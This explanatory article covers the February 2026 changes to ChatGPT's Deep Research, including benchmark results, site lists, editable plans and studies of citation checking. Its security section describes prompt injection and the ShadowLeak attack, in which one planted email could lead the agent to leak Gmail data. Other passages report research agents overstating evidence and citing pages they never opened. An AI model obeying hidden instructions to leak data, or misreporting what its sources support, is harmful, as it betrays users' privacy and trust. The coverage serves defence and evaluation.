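# The February 2026 update to ChatGPT's Deep Research and GPT-5.2 Instant

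## What Deep Research was before February 2026

Deep Research is a tool in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Given a question, it spends several minutes searching the web, reads many of the pages it finds and writes a report with citations. OpenAI launched it on 2 February 2025 and changed it substantially on 10 February 2026, letting users limit a search to chosen websites and apps, edit a plan before the work began and read the result in a full-screen viewer. The company promised "more accurate, credible reports with greater control", but by January 2026 the tool could already do more than a reader of the announcement would guess. Also on 10 February, OpenAI adjusted the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant, ChatGPT's fast model for everyday questions.

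ChatGPT has a free plan and several paid ones, and a person's plan determines how often they can use Deep Research. In February 2025, Plus cost $20 a month and Pro $200, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus just got a huge deep research upgrade*. Go, priced between Free and Plus, started in India in August 2025 at ₹399 a month and had reached 98 countries by the end of October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Organisations buy Team (which OpenAI later renamed Business), Enterprise or Edu.

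### Chat, search and Deep Research

In an ordinary chat, a language model answers from patterns it learned in training and from whatever the user has typed or uploaded. Its built-in knowledge stops at a fixed date, which for GPT-5.2 was August 2025. Search adds newer information by fetching recent pages and returning a short summary with links. Deep Research also fetches pages, but it reads and compares many more of them before it writes. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* recommends search for quick facts and Deep Research for depth. The extra reading takes time, and OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), estimates 5 to 30 minutes a run.

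In the same post, OpenAI illustrated the difference with a business question. The user asked for a table covering the ten largest developed and ten largest developing economies, with iPhone and Android adoption rates, interest in learning languages, and the change in mobile penetration over ten years. The user also wanted advice on where to launch a translation app. GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's everyday model, replied that such data were hard to compile and offered some general insights. Deep Research returned country-by-country tables. OpenAI chose the example, and the tables may contain errors even though they are complete.

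The tool can work for so long because it is an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as searches and page visits, towards a goal. The result of each step influences its choice of the next. At launch it ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had tuned for browsing and data analysis, and it moved to GPT-5.2 later. o3 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

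### One run, step by step

A user selected "deep research" in ChatGPT's message box, typed a question and attached any relevant files or spreadsheets. The tool would then ask clarifying questions, as OpenAI staff explained in a talk on the company's forum. For example, it might ask someone shopping for a commuter bike about their budget. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers who build on the same kind of model, describes clarifying the question and rewriting the prompt as steps that come before the research model starts. A developer can skip both if the prompt is detailed enough.

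Once the run began, a sidebar listed the steps taken and the sources used. Users saw summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. A second model, a specially prompted o3-mini, wrote the summaries, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the wider release.

OpenAI's launch post included a log of such summaries for one question. The question came from the easiest of the three levels of GAIA, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks for comparing AI systems). The task was to find the one article in the 2012 conference proceedings in *Scientific Reports* that does not mention plasmons (collective oscillations of electrons) or plasmonics, and name the nano-compound it studies. This can be done without knowing physics, by finding a small group of articles and ruling out the wrong ones.

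The model began with a broad search for nanoparticle articles in the journal from 2012. The results were mixed, and the log includes a mention of carbon nanoparticles in food caramels. One result, a conference paper titled "2D quasiperiodic plasmonic crystals", seemed right, and the model tried to open a page. The attempt apparently failed, because in the next summary the model considered whether the cause was an outdated browser identification or a block, and in the one after that it considered looking for a cached copy or searching for exact phrases instead.

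After further browsing, the model found four conference papers from 2012 and ruled out those that mentioned "plasmonic". It then linked the papers to the spring 2012 meeting of the European Materials Research Society and looked for a page that collected them. It also tried the news archive of a research group whose members might have listed the special issue, but ran into more access problems. It then searched again, excluding the plasmonic papers and trying likely subjects such as graphene and functional oxides.

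OpenAI cut the log off at this point to keep the benchmark's answer secret, so readers cannot tell whether the run succeeded. By then the model had made nine searches and taken ten browsing steps looking for an answer that was perhaps one word long, and much of that effort went on pages that did not open properly. A user watching the sidebar might have had the right link, but until November 2025 they would have had to restart the run to supply it.

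When a question needed arithmetic, the model wrote and ran a short Python program in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet access of its own. OpenAI gives two examples in the system card: the percentage of gold medals at the 2012 Olympics that went to Sweden, and the average rainfall in July 2023 across California, Washington and Oregon. The model could also plot graphs this way and put them in the report.

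ChatGPT notified the user when the report was ready and displayed it in the chat, with citations that could point to specific sentences or passages in the sources. For one sample report in the launch post, a researcher asked how glassy polymers take up single gases and mixtures of gases, what equations describe the process and where the predictions fail. The researcher tried to control the sources by ending the prompt with a request to include only open-source information as of 1 October 2024.

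The report gave the equations and included warnings, among them that different sets of fitted parameters can match the same pure-gas measurements and still predict quite different results for mixtures. OpenAI put the time saved at four hours. The user had no setting to enforce the condition about sources, which was only a sentence in the prompt, and had to rely on the model's guess about whether a page met it. In the log, the model chose an article from the publisher MDPI that it labeled "probably open access".

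### How OpenAI trained it

OpenAI trained Deep Research by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to make better-scoring behaviour more likely. The company had already used this method for o1, its first reasoning model. *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, from the investor newsletter Inference by Sequoia, reports how the idea arose. Fulford, one of the two research leads, recalled that gains from training on mathematics, science and coding had carried over to other fields. The team wondered what would happen if it trained a model directly on everyday tasks, and web browsing seemed a good place to start.

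OpenAI built new collections of browsing tasks for this. Some tasks had a known correct answer, which allowed automatic grading. Others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. The model worked on each task with a browser and Python, and a second reasoning model graded its output against the known answer or the rubric. OpenAI says in the system card that this training taught the model to search, click, scroll and interpret files, and to combine information from many websites, whether to find one fact or to write a long report. The model also learned to backtrack when a search failed, as it did in the nano-compound log.

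OpenAI said that hundreds of domain experts had contributed to the training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Expands Deep Research to All Paying ChatGPT Users* (2025). But in its account of the training, OpenAI did not give the number of tasks, include a sample rubric, or say whether the grader checked that each cited source supported the sentence before it. The last omission probably matters most to people relying on the reports, because a response can satisfy a rubric about content and still cite the wrong source for a claim.

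An OpenAI chart in The Decoder's *Deep Research feature now available to free ChatGPT users* gives some idea of how much the special training improved scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark of browsing tasks. The small model o4-mini scored 28.3% with a browser and Python, while the version OpenAI adapted for a lightweight Deep Research scored 45.6%. The gain was slight for the larger model, from 49.7% for o3 with the same tools to 51.5% for Deep Research. One plausible reason is that OpenAI had also trained ordinary o3 to use ChatGPT's tools by the time it came out in April 2025.

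### The launch scores

OpenAI reported results on two public benchmarks. The first, Humanity's Last Exam, has over 3,000 expert-level multiple-choice and short-answer questions in more than 100 subjects, from linguistics to rocket science. Deep Research answered 26.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.1% for o1 and 3.3% for GPT-4o.

The comparison flattered the new tool somewhat. Only Deep Research had a browser and Python, so part of its lead reflects the equipment rather than the model. (The runner-up, o3-mini at its high setting, scored 13.0% on the text-only questions.)

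Later models have beaten the launch score of 26.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led in January 2026 with 38.3%, according to an article from the University of Sydney (2026). By August, the best result on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* was 55.5%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 5 just behind at 54.9%. Anthropic has since released a successor, announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the top score may well be higher now. These figures come from different testers, who may not have allowed the same tools, so they show that the launch score has been surpassed but don't support much finer comparison.

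GAIA, the source of the nano-compound question, is closer to what Deep Research is for. Its questions call for web browsing, the use of tools and some reasoning about text and images. OpenAI reported two scores for the tool, along with the best earlier result by any system:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | 67.92% | 67.44% | 42.31% | 63.64% |
| Deep Research, one attempt | 74.29% | 69.06% | 47.6% | 67.36% |
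| Deep Research, consensus of 64 | 78.66% | 73.21% | 58.03% | 72.57% |

For the one-attempt score, which OpenAI labels pass@1, the model answers each question once. For the consensus score, cons@64, it answers each question 64 times and the most frequent answer counts. Consensus helps when wrong answers vary and correct answers agree, and it added more than ten points on the hardest level. But a ChatGPT user gets one run per question, so the one-attempt score of 67.36% is more relevant. It beat the previous best by less than four points.

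OpenAI found that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online, so it blocked several websites during the test to keep the model from looking them up. In February 2025, the company could therefore already keep Deep Research away from particular sites, a year before users got a site control of their own.

OpenAI also tested the tool internally on expert-level tasks. The pass rate rose as the model was allowed more tool calls (searches, page visits and the like), up to about 80, and OpenAI concluded that time to browse and think is important. The scale of its chart stops at 20%, so the tool apparently failed most of these tasks even at the upper limit. How long a task would take a human was a poor guide to whether the model would pass. The task's estimated economic value was more closely related to the pass rate.

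### Weaknesses OpenAI admitted

The launch post listed several limitations. Deep Research could present false statements as fact or draw wrong inferences from what it had read, though OpenAI said, based on internal evaluations, that this happened at a "notably lower rate" than with existing ChatGPT models. The tool could also have trouble telling authoritative information from rumours. The confidence it expressed did not match how often it was right, and it often failed to convey uncertainty.

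The system card contains some evidence on the first and last of these. OpenAI measured hallucination with PersonQA, a set of questions about people in 18 categories. It concluded that Deep Research was significantly more accurate than its earlier models, and that the test overstated the errors because the answer key was out of date. For example, the model could correctly name more of a well-known person's children than the key listed. External testers noticed one odd kind of hallucination, in which the model's reasoning referred to tools or abilities that it did not have.

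The evidence on how Deep Research handled uncertainty is less reassuring. In BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, some questions have a clear answer and others are ambiguous, with "unknown" as the correct choice. Deep Research was correct on 95% of the clear questions but only 63% of the ambiguous ones, because it tended not to choose "unknown". BBQ tests bias rather than research, but the result raises the concern that Deep Research might also give an answer to research questions that the web cannot settle.

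OpenAI treated prompt injection as a separate risk. In this kind of attack, someone hides text in a web page so that an AI system reading the page will mistake it for an instruction. The system might then give a false answer or leak private information from the user's conversation. OpenAI tried five kinds of attack. Before it added protections, text attacks succeeded between 1.5% and 4% of the time, and attacks in the test's multimodal part between 5% and 19%. Afterwards, most kinds never succeeded, and the highest success rate was 2.63%, or one in 38 attempts.

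OpenAI also did not let the tool build arbitrary web addresses, because an address can carry stolen data out. The company expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those in its test set. The risk grew more serious during 2025, as OpenAI gave the tool access to people's mail and documents.

### What changed during 2025

At first only Pro subscribers had Deep Research, and those in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area had to wait until 5 February. On 25 February OpenAI extended it to Plus, Team, Enterprise and Edu users. According to eWeek, reports could now include images, and the tool handled uploaded documents better.

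On 24 April OpenAI introduced the lightweight version based on o4-mini, which was cheaper to run and usually wrote shorter reports. This let the company offer Deep Research to Free users and raise the other quotas. Paid users switched to the lightweight version automatically once they had used up their runs with the full one. The monthly quotas developed as follows:

| Plan | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 24 April 2025 |
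|---|---|---|---|
| Free | none | none | 5 lightweight |
| Plus and Team | none | 10 | 10 full, 15 lightweight |
| Pro | 100 | 120 | 125 full, 125 lightweight |
| Enterprise | none | 10 | 25 (OpenAI) or 10 full (The Decoder) |

For Enterprise, OpenAI listed 25 runs, while The Decoder listed 10 with the full version and none with the lightweight one. A "month" was a 30-day period starting with the user's first run. These are the last quotas in the launch post's dated updates before February 2026. Go did not exist in April, but it includes everything in Free, so its subscribers must have had at least the five lightweight runs.

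OpenAI next connected Deep Research to private sources. It called its links to outside services "connectors" until 18 December 2025 and "apps" from then on. The first for Deep Research, on 8 May, was GitHub, where programmers keep their code. Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive followed on 12 May and Dropbox on 15 May. On 4 June OpenAI added a larger group that included Google Drive, Gmail, Google Calendar, Outlook, Teams, Box, Linear and HubSpot. It added Canva and Notion for Pro subscribers in July, and Slack in October.

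OpenAI at first withheld most of these from Plus and Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Connectors could also be tedious to use. In August, ChatGPT began to consult Gmail and Google Calendar by itself in ordinary chats, but for Deep Research the user still had to enable each one separately and select it again for every run.

Also on 4 June, OpenAI opened Deep Research to custom connectors through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to outside data and tools. An organisation could set up a server for its own database so that Deep Research could search it. Subscribers to the Pro, Team, Enterprise and Edu plans could use custom connectors, but on the organisational plans only administrators could build and deploy them.

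From 12 May, Plus, Pro and Team users could download Deep Research reports, including old ones, as PDFs with tables, images and linked citations. From 12 June, they could also use Deep Research inside projects, ChatGPT's folders for related chats and files. On 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which had a visual browser. Users could choose "agent mode" for broader research, and the original Deep Research remained in the menu.

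On 5 November, OpenAI began letting users interrupt long tasks such as Deep Research. This is the earlier change that matters most for judging the February update. In OpenAI's example, someone researching bookshelves remembers halfway through that the wall is 72 inches wide and that they can't drill. They click "update" in the sidebar and type this in, and the model adjusts without losing its progress.

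### What users could and could not do in January 2026

On 10 February 2026, OpenAI added a note to the launch post saying that users "can now", among other things, connect Deep Research to any MCP or app, track its progress in real time and interrupt a run. Deep Research already had versions of all three features, which the update may have improved. It had shown its steps in a sidebar since launch, supported MCP connectors since June 2025 and allowed interruptions since November that year.

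In January 2026, within the limits of their plan and region, users could:

- start a run on any plan, with files attached, and answer clarifying questions first;
- ask in the prompt for certain sources or kinds of source, with no guarantee that the model would comply;
- include connected apps such as Google Drive, SharePoint, Gmail, GitHub and Slack;
- connect other data through MCP, on Pro and the organisational plans;
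- follow the steps and sources in a sidebar during the run;
- interrupt the run to add information or change the request, without starting again;
- read the report in the chat and, on Plus, Pro and Team (by then Business), export it as a PDF;
- run Deep Research inside a project, or use agent mode instead.

They could not:

- restrict the web search to chosen sites through a setting;
- create and edit a research plan before the run began;
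- open the finished report in a full-screen viewer;
- draw on the larger collection of apps that OpenAI added in February.

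## The new controls over sources, plan and progress

On 10 February 2026 OpenAI added site limits, more apps, an editable plan and a full-screen report viewer to Deep Research. The rollout began that day with Plus and Pro subscribers, and OpenAI said that Free and Go users would follow "in the coming days".

The dates are less clear for organisations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* include the same announcement under the same date, and add that the update did not change administrators' access rules or the default configuration. Apps are off on those plans until an administrator enables them, so an employee could open the new Deep Research and find nothing to connect, whereas on Business they are on by default. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* have no entry about Deep Research for 10 February, but they include a notice of 19 March that OpenAI was about to remove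 the "legacy" mode and leave the current one unchanged, so Business users evidently had the new version by then.

### A new model at the same time

OpenAI also changed the model behind the tool. It left this out of the release notes but announced it on X, in a post that TestingCatalog (2026) reproduced: "Deep research in ChatGPT is now powered by GPT-5.2." The tool had previously run on o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*. GPT-5.2 comes in three versions (Instant, Thinking and Pro), and the quoted sentence doesn't specify which one OpenAI used or whether it was specially trained to browse, as o3 had been.

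This makes the update hard to judge, because a better report on 11 February than on 9 February could have come from the site list, the edited plan or the newer model. Legacy mode stayed available until 26 March, which made a fair test possible for about six weeks. A tester could have run the same questions in legacy mode, in the new version with its default settings, and in the new version with the controls in use. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the new model and any other underlying changes, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the controls. OpenAI published no such comparison with the announcement.

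The Decoder doubted that the update would change much for everyday questions. A longer generated text has more chances to contain a mistake, and a few targeted searches with a good reasoning model are often more reliable than a long report.

### What each control does

To set a site list, the user opens "Sites" in the message box, chooses "Manage sites" and enters one or more domains. A toggle then either restricts Deep Research to those sites or gives them priority while letting it search the rest of the web. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page how much priority they get, so anyone who chooses the second option still has to check the sources to see where the claims came from. The list applies only to web searches. Users choose connected apps separately, and the tool can also read any files they upload.

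A researcher can specify only some requirements with a list of domains. The polymer researcher in OpenAI's 2025 example asked for open-source information as of 1 October 2024. That researcher could now meet the open-source requirement by listing a few open-access publishers, but would still have to put the date in the prompt.

Connected apps let the tool read material behind a login, which a web search can't reach. OpenAI says users can connect "any MCP or app", but the apps available depend on the user's plan and workspace settings. Examples on the help page include document stores such as Google Drive and SharePoint, the financial and company data services FactSet and PitchBook, and Scholar Gateway, for academic literature. Some apps can also send emails or create calendar events, but Deep Research uses only their read actions, such as searching a folder or opening a document.

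Once the user has chosen the sources and entered a prompt, ChatGPT proposes a research plan, sometimes with clarifying questions. The user can change the plan before the run starts. This was new to ChatGPT, but Google's Gemini Deep Research had let users edit its plan since its release in December 2024, two months before OpenAI's tool came out. OpenAI had relied on clarifying questions. A plan also reveals misunderstandings that such questions miss. For example, if step three is "US pricing", a user who wanted European prices can correct it.

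Interruption was the oldest of the four controls, available since November 2025. Users could now also change which sources the run was allowed to use. OpenAI advises them in its training guide to watch the "running plan" and step in to clarify, narrow the scope or add sources.

### One question, with a strict site list

The same guide suggests a prompt for IT departments: compare the top three enterprise password managers by certifications, adoption and cost, give sources, and note which claims to verify with the vendors. Suppose an IT manager at a company of 4,000 people uses it.

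The manager doesn't want the report to rely on review blogs that earn commission from the products they recommend, so they enter the domains of three vendors and choose the strict setting. This works well for prices, which come from the vendors' own price pages, and for certifications, which are the ones the vendors currently advertise. The manager also has fewer pages to check afterwards. The tool's weakness at telling good sources from bad matters less, because the manager has already made most of that judgement.

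But the manager asked for the top three products and then named three, so the report can't show that a fourth is better. The only evidence on adoption will be customer numbers that the vendors chose to publish. If a security researcher has found a flaw in one of the products, or customers have left it after a breach, the best account is probably on a site that the tool may not open. Even if every sentence has an accurate citation, the report could be a poor guide to which product to buy.

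Next the manager connects SharePoint, where the company keeps its security requirements, so that ChatGPT can compare the products against them. ChatGPT proposes a plan with steps for certifications, adoption and cost, and the manager adds one for past security incidents. Under the strict list, however, ChatGPT can find only what the vendors have written about their own incidents. A user who improves the plan may therefore have to allow more sources to benefit from the change.

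Halfway through, the manager notices that the run is collecting prices for teams of ten. They interrupt, give the real number of staff and add two security news sites to the list. The run continues and keeps what it has already found. The manager could also have started with the looser setting, or run the question again on the open web and looked for disagreements between the two reports. A second run takes more time and uses another run from the monthly quota, but only this option shows what the strict list left out.

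A strict list of sites suits some questions better than others. Another of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for an overview of new pay transparency rules. Official sites are the authoritative source for what the rules are, so limiting the search to them would exclude little of use, but it would exclude many useful sources if the question were whether the rules had worked.

### Does steering improve the report?

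People who use these tools heavily seem to want to steer them. In *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked eight frequent users to run a task in their preferred deep research agent and, where it showed its progress, to say aloud when they would step in. All eight wanted to be able to redirect the agent in real time. One said that when it drifted off course, "I can only watch helplessly as it continues down that path". Another, who used OpenAI's tool, could see that it was searching or reading but not what it was looking for. The agreement among participants is not very surprising, though, because the researchers had asked for tasks in which they would want to take an active part.

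*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) presents an open-source agent that lets users pause it at any moment, edit its plan or code, and resume. The agent beat OpenAI's Deep Research on the GAIA benchmark while running in fully autonomous mode. This suggests that an agent can offer such controls without losing performance, but it isn't evidence that using them leads to better reports.

*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of feedback directly. It used 100 detailed research requests, half in English and half in Chinese, each paired with a finished report as the target. A language model shortened every request by between 10% and 90%, removing the kind of detail a user might forget to mention. Seven models then researched each shortened request twice, once alone and once with the option of asking for guidance. They could ask one round of questions during planning, up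 to three during research and one before writing. GPT-5.1 played the user. It could see the target report but was told to give only general guidance about what the user wanted.

The score, out of 100, was the average of five measures of how closely a report matched its target in meaning, structure and coverage. Feedback raised it by 6.39 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.09 to 7.82. Llama-4-Maverick, which started lowest, gained 10.96 points, and GPT-5.1, which started highest, gained 3.37. The report with feedback was better in 521 of the 700 pairs of runs and worse in 139. Reports with feedback also tended to cost more. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimated cost of a report rose from $0.99 to $2.22.

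On 30 of the tasks, Feng and colleagues also varied when two of the models could ask:

| Average score | No feedback | Planning only | Research only | Writing only | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73.71 | 75.78 | 75.27 | 74.26 | 78.39 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 53.49 | 62.31 | 57.69 | 55.18 | 63.23 |

Planning was the best single stage for both models, even though it allowed one round of questions and the research stage allowed three. This is the best evidence here for putting an editable plan at the start of a run. An early misunderstanding affects every later search, so it makes sense that correcting it early helps more.

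These numbers may not apply directly to ChatGPT. Feng and colleagues removed information from the requests and then let the models recover some of it by questioning a simulated user who had the answer, so some gain was almost inevitable. Gemini's score still rose when two people answered the questions instead, from 71.25 to 76.76 on ten tasks, compared with 78.42 with the simulated user. The score also measures how closely a report matches a target report, the one the user wanted, so a high-scoring report could repeat the target's mistakes. In the experiment, the model asks and the user answers, which is closer to the clarifying questions Deep Research has asked since February 2025 than to a user rewriting a plan unprompted.

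*SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that when a user interrupts a run to change the question, search models often go on answering the old one. In one example, a model works out that Louis Dunbar played for the Harlem Globetrotters, and the user then interrupts to ask how many countries the team has played in. A model can look up the relevant evidence and still reply with the team's name. The researchers call this answer-target anchoring.

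Thakur and colleagues tested this by splitting multi-step questions into parts and inserting the later parts while the model was working. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that had learned to search only with fixed questions, answered an average of 34% correctly on four sets of ordinary multi-step questions and 11.1% on the interrupted versions. The newer Qwen3-4B fell much less, from 41% to 36.6%. The researchers then trained both models on runs with interruptions at random moments, deleting any premature answers so that the models could not reuse them. Accuracy on interrupted questions rose to 31.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 44.6% for Qwen3-4B. Adding a reward for reasoning that resembled the updated request more than the earlier one raised accuracy to 39.6% and 45.1%. Neither model got worse at uninterrupted questions.

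These models are far smaller than GPT-5.2, and the difference between the two tested suggests that better models may be less affected. The interruptions were also more drastic than most real ones because they replaced the question, whereas the IT manager only corrected a number. Still, OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how reliably Deep Research follows a change of direction. After a large change, users may want to check that the report answers the new question.

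Neither *IDRBench* nor *SteerSearch* compared searching chosen sites with searching the open web. The site list is the most prominent new control, and OpenAI's word "credible" most plausibly refers to it. But the case for it rests on reasoning like that in the password-manager example, without a measurement of how much it helps.

### The security cost of more sources

A tool that reads private documents and unfamiliar web pages in the same run is exposed to prompt injection, in which hidden text is treated as an instruction. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) calls the combination of three features the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that a stranger could have written, and a way to send information out. Deep Research with a connected mailbox had all three. If any one is missing, an attacker may still be able to spoil an answer but can't easily steal data.

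The danger was already real in 2025, when researchers at the security company Radware found a flaw, which they named ShadowLeak, that could have let an attacker obtain private information from a user's Gmail by sending a single email. It affected people who had connected Gmail to Deep Research and asked for a report that also drew on the web, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. The victim did not have to click anything. The data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network would not have seen it.

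The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* names Gabi Nakibly, Zvika Babo and Maor Uziel as the researchers who demonstrated the attack. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 3 September 2025, about two weeks before Radware published its findings, and that Radware saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it. OpenAI's prompt-injection tests from the tool's launch month came about four months before the Gmail connection. Each new connection gives hostile text another place to enter, which earlier tests can't cover.

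The February 2026 controls partly address this risk. A strict site list keeps out pages from unlisted sites, which removes many of the places where an attacker could plant text. It does not block a malicious comment on a listed site. It also would not have kept out the email in the ShadowLeak attack, because mail arrives through an app and the list covers only the web. OpenAI presents the list as a way to focus research and does not promise that it blocks outgoing requests.

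Read-only access prevents a different kind of harm, because a hijacked run can't use the mail app to send a message or the document store to delete or alter a file. It can still read whatever the app lets it read, and the information could leave by another route. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page for the security setting of that name, tells administrators that stolen data is less likely to leave through read actions in trusted apps, but that the apps still contain data worth stealing. In the password-manager example, the SharePoint folder of security requirements holds such data.

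OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026, three days after the Deep Research update. It was initially available on Enterprise, Edu and two other organisational plans. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says it is meant for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to Business accounts that customers manage themselves. It is optional, and OpenAI says most people don't need it.

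With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request that could carry private information to an attacker. The software enforces this as a fixed rule, which holds even when the model fails to recognise an attack and follows a hidden instruction. OpenAI turns off any feature for which it can't give "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety", including Deep Research. Deep Research chooses each new page based on what it has just read, then requests that page from the live web. This is how it finds obscure sources, but an attacker would try to exploit the same process. Agent mode is off for the same reason.

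Willison wrote that the design "looks really good to me". OpenAI acknowledges that a stored page or an uploaded file can still contain a hidden instruction that makes an answer wrong, and that data could still escape through apps an administrator has left enabled or undiscovered techniques.

Someone who normally works in Lockdown Mode has to turn it off for any chat in which they want a Deep Research report. They can reduce the risk by leaving apps disconnected during the run, so an attacker has little private data to take. The IT manager would then compare the finished report with the company's security requirements by hand, which is slower but keeps the SharePoint folder out of a run that reads the open web.

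## The full-screen report viewer and how readers check a report

Since 10 February 2026, finished Deep Research reports have opened in a full-screen window separate from the chat. *ChatGPT’s deep research tool adds a built-in document viewer* (Roth, 2026), an article in The Verge, describes the layout shown in a video OpenAI shared, with a table of contents on the left and a list of sources on the right. OpenAI's help page also lists an activity history, which shows how the research progressed. Readers can download the report as a PDF, a Word document or a Markdown file (plain text with simple marks for headings and links).

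### Which parts were new

Before the update, the report was a long chat message, with any follow-up questions underneath. Popular Science's *How to use ChatGPT as a personal AI research assistant* told readers to use the copy button if they wanted the report elsewhere.

| | Before the update | In the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A message in the chat | A separate full-screen window |
| Contents list | None | Left-hand column, for jumping to a section |
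| Sources | Links in the text and a sidebar | Citations in the text and a right-hand column |
| Steps taken | A sidebar, from the start of the run | An activity history with the finished report |
| Download | PDF, on some paid plans | PDF, Word or Markdown |

The sources column was the least new of these features. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Deep Research Mode Gets a Fullscreen Document Viewer* noted that readers could "still" expand it to see the citations, which is consistent with the sidebar in OpenAI's 2025 launch post. The separate window and the contents list were new. The Word and Markdown downloads seem to have been new too, since OpenAI's 2025 release notes mention only PDF.

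A contents list is useful because people often don't read these reports from top to bottom. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from Asta, a research assistant made by the Allen Institute for AI. One of Asta's tools answers scientific questions with a cited report in collapsible sections. Users opened sections out of order in 52.4% of reports and skipped the introduction 43% of the time. Half of them (50.5%) also came back to an earlier report, typically some hours later. Asta's design probably encourages some of this skipping, because readers have to click on each section to see its text. Even so, a contents list lets returning readers go straight to the section they need instead of scrolling through a chat.

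A Word file is also easier to circulate for comments than a chat message. Deleting the chat deletes the copy of the report in ChatGPT, but not the downloaded file. OpenAI doesn't say whether the downloads include the activity history. If they don't, a colleague who receives the file can follow the citations but can't see how the agent arrived at them.

Readers who commented on the MacRumors article were not very impressed. One said the viewer was like Google's NotebookLM, and another thought Anthropic's Claude had offered something similar for a while. The second also expected to keep spending a lot of time verifying what the model wrote.

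### What a source list can show

Suppose the IT manager's report on password managers says a vendor holds a security certificate, and cites a page on the vendor's site. The manager might want to know whether that page exists, whether the agent opened it during the run, and whether it supports the claim.

The viewer makes the first of these easy to settle. The page is in the sources column, and clicking on it shows whether it loads. (A dead link is not proof that the model invented the page, because websites move things around.)

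It is harder to tell whether the agent opened the page. The activity history may help, as the nano-compound log did when pages failed to open, but that log's entries were summaries, not a raw record of page visits. OpenAI also doesn't define "sources used", the help page's name for the source list. The phrase could cover a page that the agent read in full or one that it saw only as a few lines in search results.

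In some systems, most citations point to pages the model did not open. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined 65 reports from each of two models with a web search tool. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited, or 19%. For the rest, it relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none of the cited pages. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 explicitly fetched only 34 of its 1,458 cited documents, or 2%. Neither system was ChatGPT's Deep Research, which may well open far more pages because OpenAI trained it to click through them. But the figures show that a citation alone is poor evidence that a model has read the page.

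This matters because a source often states its qualifications in the body of the text, where a snippet may not reach. Singha Roy and colleagues tested the effect by having both models write their reports again from the full text of the documents they had cited. A language model then judged whether each of a report's main conclusions went materially beyond the evidence:

| Share of conclusions materially overstated | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
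|---|---|---|
| Original report, from web search | 29% | 61% |
| Rewritten from the full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents, plus instructions to match claims to evidence | 12% | 25% |

Access to the documents helped a little on its own and much more with the instructions. The percentages are rough, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings of material overstatement. Comparisons between rows are more reliable because the same judge scored every row.

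The viewer can't show whether a page supports the sentence, so the manager has to find the relevant passage and compare the two. A citation that points to a specific passage shortens the search, but the manager still has to check, for example, that the certificate hasn't expired and that it covers the product, not just the vendor's data centre.

A claim can pass this test and still mislead. In one example from Singha Roy and colleagues, a report addressed how an AI system can learn new tasks without losing what it already knows. It concluded that protection for the old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". Some of the evidence in its sources favoured soft protection, but other evidence showed that freezing works too. A reader who opened one supportive source would have approved the sentence. They would have needed to read the report's other sources on the same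 point to notice the problem.

### How many claims to check

Few people will check every citation in a long report, but a partial check can still find unsupported claims. Suppose 10% of a report's cited claims are unsupported (a round number for illustration, not a measured rate for Deep Research). A claim picked at random then has a 90% chance of being supported, and the chance that ten such claims are all supported is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A reader who checks ten therefore has about a 65% chance of finding at least one unsupported claim. Checking 20 raises that chance to 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

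The result depends heavily on the error rate, which the reader doesn't know:

| Unsupported claims in the report | Chance of finding one in 10 checks | Chance of finding one in 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

The calculation makes three assumptions. The first is that the reader picks claims at random. Checking the first ten claims doesn't meet this assumption, because errors may be concentrated in a later section. One way to pick at random is to download the Word file, number the cited claims and draw numbers.

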